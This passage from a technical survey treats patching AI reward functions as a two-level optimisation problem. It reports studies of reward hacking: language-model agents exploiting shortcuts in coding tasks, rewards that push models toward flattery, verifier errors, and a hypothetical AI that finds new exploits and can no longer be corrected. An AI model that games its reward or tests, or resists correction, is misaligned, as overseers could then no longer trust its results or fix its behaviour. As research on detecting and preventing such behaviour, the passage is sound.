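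Shen and colleagues prove that a large λ makes the substitution safe. For example, if the designer's loss lies between −1 and 1, setting λ to 200 ensures that the policy in an exact solution scores within 0.01 of the agent's best response. But their convergence theorem guarantees only that the method approaches a *stationary point* of the penalised problem, where no small change makes a noticeable difference. This point might be the best patch, one that is only better than its neighbours, or part of a flat region. With τ = 0.01, a bonus of 0.5 on the second route is in such a region, so a gradient method could stop there even though the patch has had no effect.

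The theorem also assumes that the scores change smoothly with x and y, and that the agent has a preference for randomness, or something similar, to guarantee a single best response. The method's errors in finding that response must be small on average, though not necessarily in every round. A stronger penalty requires smaller steps, and therefore more rounds.

In ten randomly generated games with 100 states and five actions for each side, the method got better results for the designer than a simpler approach in which each side followed its own gradient and ignored the other's reaction. Shen and colleagues also applied it to three Atari games, using a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of play. It matched an established method in one game and did better in the other two. The Atari agents were neural networks, for which nobody can confirm that the errors are small enough, even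 on average. Gradient methods can therefore handle much larger problems than exact solvers, but they give much weaker guarantees about how good the result is.

### Security games

The best evidence that people can use bilevel solvers in practice comes from security. In a *Stackelberg security game*, a planner chooses how often to guard each of several targets, and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks the target that suits him best. Like a designer, the planner must anticipate the other side's best response.

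Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the planner's problem is easy if she knows the attacker's preferences. For each target, she can use linear programming to find the best schedule under which the attacker would choose that target, then pick the best of these. If the attacker could be any of several types, the problem is NP-hard. The following year, police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols with a program called ARMOR, which used mixed-integer programming to handle several types of attacker. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted similar programs.

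These problems can be enormous if the planner writes them out in full. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten teams of air marshals to 100 flights, one flight per team. An attacker who will choose a single flight cares only about the chance that marshals are on it, so the planner can work with 100 probabilities instead. But Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2010 that the problem is NP-hard again if each team flies a tour of three or more flights.

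So an NP-hard design problem can still be manageable enough for daily use. However, the planners could describe everything the attacker might do with a fairly short list of targets, which someone patching an AI system often can't do. The programs' adoption also shows only that they could compute schedules, not that real attackers respond as the model predicts.

### Patches that almost work

An approximate solver can return a patch that is larger than necessary or one that is too small, and these errors have very different consequences for safety. A patch that is 50 per cent larger than necessary still changes the agent's behaviour, while one that is 1 per cent too small may not change it at all.

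The limit of 1.52 in the Austin example applies to overpayment, so the driver still goes where the company wants. STAR's guarantee is similar if the budget can stretch. If the robot's designer has a firm limit of 10, she has to run STAR with a budget of about 9.1 so that the extra 10 per cent still fits. She is then guaranteed only the best value achievable with 9.1, which is 7, although a budget of 10 could have given her a value of 10.

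A larger penalty than necessary is usually harmless if it applies to something the agent should never do. Bonuses need more care because the agent may find another way to collect them, like the robot that prolonged its cleaning to get more reward.

Even an optimal patch can be fragile. The smallest bonus that works leaves the agent indifferent between the intended policy and an alternative, so its behavior depends on how it breaks the tie. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest adding a tiny extra bonus to every action in the intended policy. Each extra bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so an agent that deviates at any point loses more than it can make up afterwards. They prove that this works in any environment where the agent can't return to an earlier state, and that the total extra can be as small as the designer likes. However, the patch may still fail if the designer has slightly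 misjudged the agent's objective.

Wu and colleagues deal with such errors by adding a *margin*. A patch has a margin of c if the intended behaviour remains a best response whenever the errors in the bonuses add up to less than c. In one of their examples, an attacker can go straight to a target worth 3 or pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. The defender wants the attacker to visit the decoy and can make it look valuable by giving it a bonus. A bonus of 1 makes the two routes equal, so the margin is zero. With a bonus of 1.2, the margin is 0.2, and the attacker still visits the decoy if it sees the bonus as only 1.1.

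The defender can't always create a margin. If her budget is exactly 1, she can only create a tie, and an attacker that breaks ties against her will never visit the decoy. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal patch with a margin exists if and only if the defender can get her best result without using the whole budget. Their proof covers the case where she cares only about whether the attacker reaches the places where she can put a bonus, and they leave the general case open.

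They tested the idea in two grid worlds and on a network of computers under attack, each with a budget of 4. The standard method found any optimal placement of rewards, while theirs looked for the optimal placement with the largest margin. The last two columns of the table give the defender's payoff when the attacker picks whichever of its best or very nearly best responses is worst for her:

| Test | Reward placed, standard method | Reward placed, largest margin | Payoff if ties go her way (both methods) | Worst payoff, standard method | Worst payoff, largest margin |
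|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 36 squares | 3.72 | 3.99 | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 |
| Grid of 100 squares | 2.90 | 4.00 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| Computer network | 1.22 | 4.00 | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

On the computer network, the standard solution loses more than half its value if near-ties are resolved unfavorably. The margin prevents this but uses more than three times as much reward. Wu and colleagues were looking for the largest margin available, so a smaller one would have used less reward.

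The margin also takes more computing time. The solver has to keep the intended behaviour a best response after each bonus goes up or down by c, which adds two sets of conditions for every place where the defender can put a bonus. It also has to find the largest workable c by trial and error, which typically took 10 to 20 steps. At up to 354 seconds a step, the grid of 36 squares could have taken up to two hours.

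Trained agents rarely find the exact optimum, so it matters how a patch performs when the agent makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues model this with the same preference for randomness as before. They prove that, with a margin, the designer keeps at least the following share of her best payoff:

$$1 - \frac{2\tau \ln|A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}$$

Here b is the difference between the agent's best and next-best scores under the patch, among policies that don't choose at random. With four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, she keeps at least 72 per cent. With τ = 0.01 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing, although the actual result may be much better. In the smaller grid with τ = 0.01, the patch with a margin yielded 0.429 and the standard patch 0.335. With τ = 0.1 the attacker was so erratic that neither patch yielded even 0.002.

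A larger bonus doesn't always create a useful margin. Suppose the designer wants the agent to pass through a certain square but can put a bonus only on the final square, and two routes lead there, only one of which passes through the desired square. Both routes collect the same bonus, so the agent stays indifferent between them however large the bonus is. A designer who can edit the reward for every step can avoid this problem by rewarding the desired square directly.

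The ε in Banihashem and colleagues' problem is also a margin, because an agent that falls slightly short of the optimum still avoids the forbidden actions. In their tests, a larger ε raised the cost of the patches, but less for Constrain-and-Optimize than for the patch based on the best permitted policy, because Constrain-and-Optimize accounts for that cost when it chooses a policy. A generous margin on a penalty may have almost no drawback for a developer who can change rewards freely. It protects her against errors in how she modelled the known alternatives, but not against a behaviour she left out, such as cocaine in the heroin story.

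## Patching learned reward models

Most of the methods described so far start from a hand-written reward function. Chatbot developers usually can't write one, because nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer. Instead, they train a second network to predict people's judgements and use its output as the reward. To patch the objective, they have to change what this network has learned or add something to its output.

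### From comparisons to an objective

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard procedure, which has two stages. In the first, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The *reward model* gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). Its training relies on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

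$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people choose the first is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a question would not change them. The network also scores answers unlike any that people have compared, and these scores may be badly wrong.

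In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The model is now the policy π, and it pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, which is usually the same model before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If the policy can take any form, the solution is to multiply the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

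Suppose the reference policy flatters the user 10 per cent of the time and otherwise answers honestly. The reward model wrongly scores flattery 2 and honesty 1. If β is 1, the best policy flatters 23 per cent of the time. If β is 0.2, it flatters 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 1.5 from the score for flattery would then bring the figure below 1 per cent. The drift penalty limits the harm an error in the reward can do without correcting the error.

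### Where the theorems stop applying

Each part of this procedure has a counterpart in the two-level problem, though often a much vaguer one:

| Part of the problem | In most of the theorems | With a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's original objective, A | A known reward for each state and action | The reward model's score minus the drift penalty |
| The patch, x | Bonuses, or changes to individual rewards | New comparisons, an added term or a different β |
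| The agent's options, Y | Every policy in a fully described environment | Whatever the network can learn to do |
| The designer's value, D | A known reward function or a list of forbidden actions | People's judgements of the answers they have seen |

The drift penalty simplifies one part of the problem by giving the agent a single best response that changes smoothly with the reward, as a preference for randomness did in the gradient methods. When there are only two possible answers, the designer can work out the effect of any patch by hand.

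Nobody can write out the table of rewards for real answers, because an answer of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible forms. Patching is still hard in the worst case, because a network can reproduce any small table of rewards, and a method that solved the same problem for every network would also have to solve the hard tabular instances. But Banihashem and colleagues measure a patch by its changes to individual rewards, whereas a few hundred new comparisons can shift the score of every answer at once. Their theorem doesn't cover the problem of choosing those comparisons.

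The theorems also assume that the agent finds its best response, or comes within a fixed margin of it. Training a large network guarantees neither. The agent may never discover the behaviour that would defeat a patch, or may discover it only after much longer training, so even a perfect calculation of the best response could poorly predict what the trained agent will do.

The most serious gap is that D is not stated explicitly. A designer may recognise a bad answer when she reads it, but she can't give a solver a formula for identifying one. As in the heroin story, more computing power wouldn't help. In the flattery example, the policy with the highest score would still flatter, even if a perfect solver found it. Better optimisation would make the result worse, because the error is in the reward.

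### What training records can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this difference between information and computation precise. The paper studies agents rewarded by a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. Its verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose a developer keeps a complete record of training, including every question, answer, verdict and change to the network, and wants to know whether the agent is learning to give wrong answers that pass.

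Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to determine whether any accepted answers are wrong. Two worlds can have the same verifier even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

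A method that uses only the record cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. For any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, the opposite division is also possible, so a change that helps in one case does harm in the other.

These results hold however much computing power the developer has. They assume that every labelling of the accepted answers is possible. Someone who reads the answers can usually rule out many labellings, but doing so adds information that the record doesn't contain. The same reasoning applies to a learned reward model once its training has finished, because the agent's training then depends only on the scores.

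An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how much a little outside information can help. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the others. After the model had gone through ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of its answers to test questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

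Moya and colleagues then added *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. They used the results to lower the probability of known errors, in a way designed not to slow the rise in acceptance. The model got 97.2 per cent of the test questions right when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent when they audited a random quarter.

The task was favourable because the hint led to one common kind of error and the audits were always accurate. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the agent produces, which is much harder to achieve when errors are rare and varied.

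### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and the designer checks 100,000 independent samples. The probability that she sees no failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

or about 90 per cent. She would need about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure even once. A service that handles 100 million similar requests a day would meet it about 100 times a day.

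Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a related result about people and AI systems that exchange messages until their estimates of how good the outcomes are nearly match. They learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. For any procedure of a certain type, Nayebi constructs a task in which two participants' beliefs differ by about ν and the procedure needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If they disagree about a state whose probability is exponentially small in the total number of states, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with that total.

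Nayebi concludes that with many possible states and limited samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The proof shows only that a particular kind of sampling can miss a rare state in a specially constructed case. Reward hacking also requires the agent to reach such a state and score well there. Nayebi advises concentrating tests on the situations that matter most for safety. If testers can find a type of input on which the failure occurs once in a thousand tries, 100,000 samples of that type will contain about 100 failures.

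Another of Nayebi's results applies even to participants with unlimited computing power. If N participants have to agree on M objectives to within ε, some cases require them to exchange on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of information. Twice as many objectives require twice as much communication, and twice as many participants require four times as much. This is prohibitive only if the numbers are enormous, so it supports Nayebi's advice to keep the list of objectives short, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible.

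Training can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 3 points above all the others. With β at 0.2, the best policy gives this answer about 77 per cent of the time. The designer would probably not have found the problem by sampling from the reference policy.

However, an agent that learns by trial and error can't reinforce an answer until it has produced it, so it may never find this one. If it does, anyone who reads a few of the agent's new answers will soon come across the failure, although they still have to recognise it as one. This is a reason to patch in rounds, checking what the agent does after each change, instead of trying to find every error beforehand.

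### Rewards that can't be hacked

A designer might hope to avoid these rounds by choosing a reward that is safe to optimise from the start. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They compare a *proxy*, the reward used in training, with the true reward. The two are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

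$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

Here J is the total reward a policy collects on average. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the two rewards are unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

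This changes when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Under the first proxy, the policies score 0.6 and 0.5, but their value to the owner is 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Because scores are weighted sums of rewards, each reward function has a direction of change in which its score rises fastest. If these directions differ, some small change in the policy raises one score and lowers the other. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered, because there is still room for small changes in every direction.

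The result is different if the agent has a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues stated that, in this case, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies without merely copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition. If we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The correction excludes only special cases like this and does not change the result for random policies.

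Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether a *simplification* of the true reward exists on a finite list. A simplification may turn some preferences into ties, but it can't reverse a preference or break a tie.

These results concern whether a proxy with a certain property exists, not how long it takes to find one, so they aren't complexity results and would still hold for a designer with unlimited computing power. They also don't determine whether a patch will work. One misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, but the agent may never learn either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking.

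An unhackable proxy can also give bad results. The proxy that ignores the kitchen doesn't reward the robot for cleaning it, and the owner loses a third of the total value if the kitchen stays dirty. A designer needs the trained agent to behave acceptably, which is different from needing the proxy to rank every pair of policies correctly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to errors in a simulated environment. If the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, an imperfect simulation will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order. A simulation can therefore mislead a designer who uses it to predict the effect of a patch, even if her reward function is perfect.

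### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the process of patching in rounds. The designer writes a reward function, and a network learns a correction g to add to it:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\mathrm{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and t is the number of the round. The correction is a patch in the sense used throughout, but nobody calculates the agent's response to it in advance. Each round has four steps:

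1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record examples of its behaviour and of a reference policy's behaviour.
3. Ask which example in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction so that the total reward agrees with these judgements.

Many corrections would fit the same judgements. The method favours those that leave the reward unchanged where it already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse example over raising the score of the better one. The resulting patches therefore tend to be small and made up mostly of penalties, but the method doesn't search for the smallest patch.

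Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules even when infections were low |
| Giving insulin to a patient | Put the cost of treatment first | Low costs but poor health |
| Controlling cars on a motorway | Rewarded average speed | Cars blocked a slip road so that others couldn't join |
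| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Some tomatoes never got water |

The largest task described each state with 312 numbers, and the longest ran for 5,760 steps, so most of these problems are far too large for methods that need a complete table. The judgements came from a program that knew the true reward and made occasional random errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each method three times.

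In all four tasks, repair beat the reference policy and, by the end, did at least as well as every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Some alternatives were unstable because a small change in the learned reward could cause a large change in behaviour. A perfect planner creates the same difficulty for someone adjusting a bonus.

When agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. A patch can therefore appear to work because the agent hasn't trained long enough to exploit what is left of the flaw.

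Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if a round leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements of a particular kind, comparisons between all possible examples from the two policies, and an agent that finds its best response exactly. Even then, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy performs poorly. The experiments are better evidence that repair is useful, but it is unclear how well it would work with real people's judgements or with language models.

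### Preparing for the worst of many rewards

Repair depends on new judgements in every round. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider what a designer can do with only a proxy and a reference policy. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy in the situations the reference policy encounters. Many reward functions fit this description. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

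$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; J(\pi, R)$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of all reward functions with the assumed correlation, scaled to the same average and spread. This problem also has two levels, and the inner one involves infinitely many reward functions. But Liu, Sun and Zheng solve the inner level with a formula, so the agent needs only ordinary training with a modified objective.

The formula also gives a guarantee. Suppose both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how differently it divides its time among states and actions. Its improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

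$$\rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

If ρ is 0.6, a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1.25 improves the true reward by at least 0.2. If more training raises P to 2 and χ² to 8, the proxy reward doubles but the guaranteed improvement falls to −0.4, so the agent may be worse than the reference policy. The modified objective discourages this by penalising drift more heavily when the correlation is weak.

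Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on the same four tasks and on a language-model task, where a 70-million-parameter network supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter network stood in for the true reward. They ran each task five times. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents from an earlier method that also penalised drift, and achieved competitive true rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Their main method had higher and more consistent results over a wide range of levels.

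But a designer rarely knows ρ. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee may fail.

The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy encounters. In unfamiliar situations, the assumed correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be. Agents trained with the earlier method sometimes entered unfamiliar situations because the network that estimated drift had too little training. More training greatly reduced this problem. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, possibly because it couldn't recognise rare ones. A large penalty for entering unfamiliar situations is useful only if the system can detect them.

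### What happens after a patch

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and make its flaws harder to exploit. Thaman (*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 2026) measured how well this works for language-model agents that can run commands and edit files. The tasks included processing data, examining logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution but also left shortcuts open, as public tests of coding agents often do. Thaman tested 13 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and recorded whether they succeeded and whether they used an exploit.

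Thaman then *hardened* the environment by restricting access to files, checking each step and protecting the scoring process, among other measures. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The most effective measure, stricter protection of the scoring process, reduced exploits by 41.5 per cent on its own.

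These patches worked well without anyone solving a two-level problem. But Thaman tested finished models and didn't retrain them in the hardened environment, so the experiment shows how many exploits the patches blocked, not what the models would have learned to do in response.

Making the honest solution harder had the opposite effect. Thaman created versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and other complications, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including these six:

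| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate on harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all the models is clear. A designer who checks a patch only on easy tasks may overestimate how well it will work on harder ones.

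The type of training seems to matter too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Its exploit rate on the standard tasks was 13.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Detection is another weak point. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a monitor that looked only for these justifications would miss the other 28 per cent. Thaman's detector used fixed rules for six known categories. A manual check of 50 runs it had passed found no missed exploits, but the rules might not catch a new kind of exploit from a later model. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep adapting the environments.

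The experiment with simulated regulations by Liu, Mou and colleagues tests the longer process better, because the model continued training after each patch and kept finding new loopholes. The low exploit rate after hardening may therefore not last once training resumes.

New exploits also followed patches in the OpenAI, Qwen and Cursor cases described earlier. These cases don't show how often this happens. Developers have less reason to write about a patch that worked, so the published cases probably make new exploits after a patch look more common than they are.

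## Whether the designer must out-compute the agent

The designer chooses a patch before the agent responds to it. To be sure in advance that a patch will work, she seems to need to consider everything the agent might do, and to repeat this for every patch she could use. If so, she may need far more computing power than the agent.

### One search or a million

Call a strategy an *exploit* of a patch if the designer finds it unacceptable but it scores at least as high, under the patched objective, as the behaviour she intends. If a patch has no exploits, the agent's best response must be acceptable. Write E(x, y) for "strategy y exploits patch x". The agent and the designer then face different questions:

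$$\text{agent: } \exists y \; E(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{designer: } \exists x \; \forall y \; \neg E(x,y)$$

The agent must determine whether any strategy exploits a given patch. This problem is in NP if a single strategy can be scored and judged quickly, because anyone shown an exploit can then quickly confirm that it works. The designer must determine whether there is a patch that no strategy exploits, which has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ problem. Some problems of this form, such as bilevel integer programming, are among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ.

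Suppose 20 bits describe a patch and 30 bits describe a strategy, so there are about a million patches and a billion strategies. An agent that tries every strategy against one patch makes about a billion evaluations. A designer who tries every strategy against every patch makes 2⁵⁰ evaluations, or about 10¹⁵. At a billion evaluations a second, the agent needs about one second and the designer needs about 13 days.

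The designer needs that long only if good patches are extremely rare. If one patch in ten has no exploits, she can expect to find one after about ten tries, which takes about ten seconds.

### A box that maximises any function

Real agents don't try every strategy. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment to study what happens when search takes little compute. A magic box called Opt is given a program U that assigns a number to every string of n bits. The box returns the string with the highest number, which takes only n times as much compute as running U once.

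Someone who didn't care about safety could build a powerful AI by using the box twice. The first use finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward signal. The second finds a policy that earns a high reward according to those predictions. Christiano asked whether the box could also be used, with few extra resources, to build an equally capable AI that stays responsive to its users' instructions.

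The box makes it easy to test a patch. The designer writes a program that outputs 1 if a strategy exploits the patch and 0 if it doesn't, and asks the box for the maximum. If the result is not an exploit, there are none. With the same 20 and 30 bits as before, the costs are:

| Who searches, and how | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Agent tries every strategy against one patch | 2³⁰, about 1 billion |
| Agent uses the box | 30 |
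| Designer tries every strategy against every patch | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |
| Designer goes through the patches and tests each with the box | 2²⁰ × 30, about 31 million |
| Designer uses a box that can run another box inside it | 20 × 30 = 600 |

The box greatly reduces the designer's work, but it reduces the agent's work by the same factor. With or without it, the designer needs about a million times as many evaluations as the agent, because she runs one search for every patch.

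The last row would almost close the gap, but Christiano's box can't do what that row describes. In a comment on Christiano's post, Buck explained that we can use the box to search for inputs on which a given policy behaves badly, but to search for a policy whose worst case is good, we would have to use the box inside the function we pass to it. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that instantly answers any question of a certain class, and Buck described the box as an NP oracle, not a Σ₂ᵖ oracle.

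Buck also pointed out that, as a fallback, a designer can obtain a policy by any method, use the box to look for an input on which the policy behaves badly, and refuse to run it if there is one. In the worst case, the resulting system does nothing.

### Complexity classes for alignment

Another commenter, Wei Dai, assigned a complexity class to each part of the alignment problem. The idea came from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which compared methods of supervising AI with complexity classes by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program. A judge working alone can solve problems in P. A judge who checks answers proposed by an AI can reach NP, and adding a second AI to look for flaws in the proposal extends this to Σ₂ᵖ. A debate with polynomially many turns reaches PSPACE. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies, and that they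 don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Wei Dai's list, for a designer who has Christiano's box, is as follows:

| Task | Class |
|---|---|
| Build an unaligned AI | P, or at most NP |
| Confirm that an alleged flaw in a design is real | P |
| Check whether a design has a flaw | NP or coNP |
| Design an aligned AI | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Determine that aligned AI is impossible | Π₂ᵖ |
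| Determine whether some aligned design comes with a clear argument that it is aligned | NP |
| Determine whether there is a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible | NP |

Π₂ᵖ is the mirror image of Σ₂ᵖ. Here it covers the claim that every design has a flaw.

Wei Dai offered the list as a question and gave no reductions, so the list describes the logical form of each task but doesn't prove that any of them is hard. Christiano replied that he doubted the difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters much in practice. Both classes contain problems that nobody can solve, so a designer has to rely on some special structure in the problem either way. He also thought that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument that shows why, though he accepted that this isn't guaranteed.

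Wei Dai answered with an example from cryptography. A single researcher can find a flaw in a cipher. Researchers become confident that a cipher has no flaw only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Designing a fast and secure cipher takes a government-sponsored contest that involves the whole field. This suggests that tasks of the Σ₂ᵖ form take more effort. But people can succeed at them, since one such contest produced AES, which is now the standard cipher for much of the internet.

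The second-last task on the list suggests a way around the designer's disadvantage. She can consider only patches that come with an argument she can check quickly, and search for the patch and the argument together. If the argument is 10,000 bits long, one use of the box takes 10,020 evaluations of the checking program, however many strategies the agent has. But a good patch may have no argument that short.

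### Proposing patches and finding exploits in turn

Without such an argument, the designer can still avoid testing every patch. Engineers who generate programs automatically use a method called *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, analyse mathematically. Applied to patches, it works like this:

1. Find a patch that withstands every exploit discovered so far. If there is none, no patch works.
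2. Search for an exploit of that patch.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise the patch works.

The box can do the first two steps because each is a single search. With 20-bit patches and 30-bit strategies, ten rounds take 300 evaluations to look for exploits and 900 to find patches that withstand the growing list of exploits. The total is 1,200, far below 31 million.

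The number of rounds depends on how many patches each exploit eliminates. Suppose a coding agent can use 20 kinds of command, and a patch specifies which kinds to penalise, so there are about a million possible patches. Five of the kinds each allow an exploit, and the designer wants to penalise as few kinds as possible. She starts with no penalties. Each exploit reveals one more kind that she has to penalise, which eliminates half of the remaining patches. After five exploits, the sixth search finds no more, and she is done.

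Now suppose she has to choose one of a million seeds for generating an automatic test. For every seed but one, the agent can pass the test without doing the work by memorising a set of answers that fails with any other seed. Each exploit eliminates only one seed, so she may need about a million rounds, and every extra bit in the seed doubles this number. She would do better to check the seeds one by one with the box, because after about 1,800 rounds the growing list of exploits makes the alternating method take more computation.

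*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) connects the number of rounds with *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples with which a helpful teacher could always identify the right answer. It also proves that finding the answer with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, even when the possible answers and examples are finite. Jha and Seshia found that using the smallest available counterexample, or exploit, in each round instead of an arbitrary one doesn't let the method solve any more problems. If every counterexample must stay within a size set by earlier examples, the method can solve some problems that the ordinary version can't, but it fails on others that the ordinary version can solve.

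The heroin story follows the same loop. Penalising heroin alone is like choosing a seed, because it leaves all the neighbouring exploits in place. Penalising a whole category of behaviour, like penalising one kind of command, can eliminate many exploits at once. According to Arbital, people will struggle to define the right category. For example, an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated, even though "poisonous" is a single word.

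The two loops also end differently. In counterexample-guided search, the set of strategies is fixed, so the designer can stop once a search finds no exploit. In Arbital's story, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well, but then it becomes more capable and discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then, the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. If the new strategies take 40 bits to describe instead of 30, the box needs only ten more evaluations to test a patch against them, but the programmers have to know about these strategies and run the search before the AI can use them.

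This search also needs an accurate model of the agent and a formal test for exploits. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired rewards in rounds, they instead trained a real agent and asked for judgements of its behaviour, so they could not show that no exploits remained.

### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

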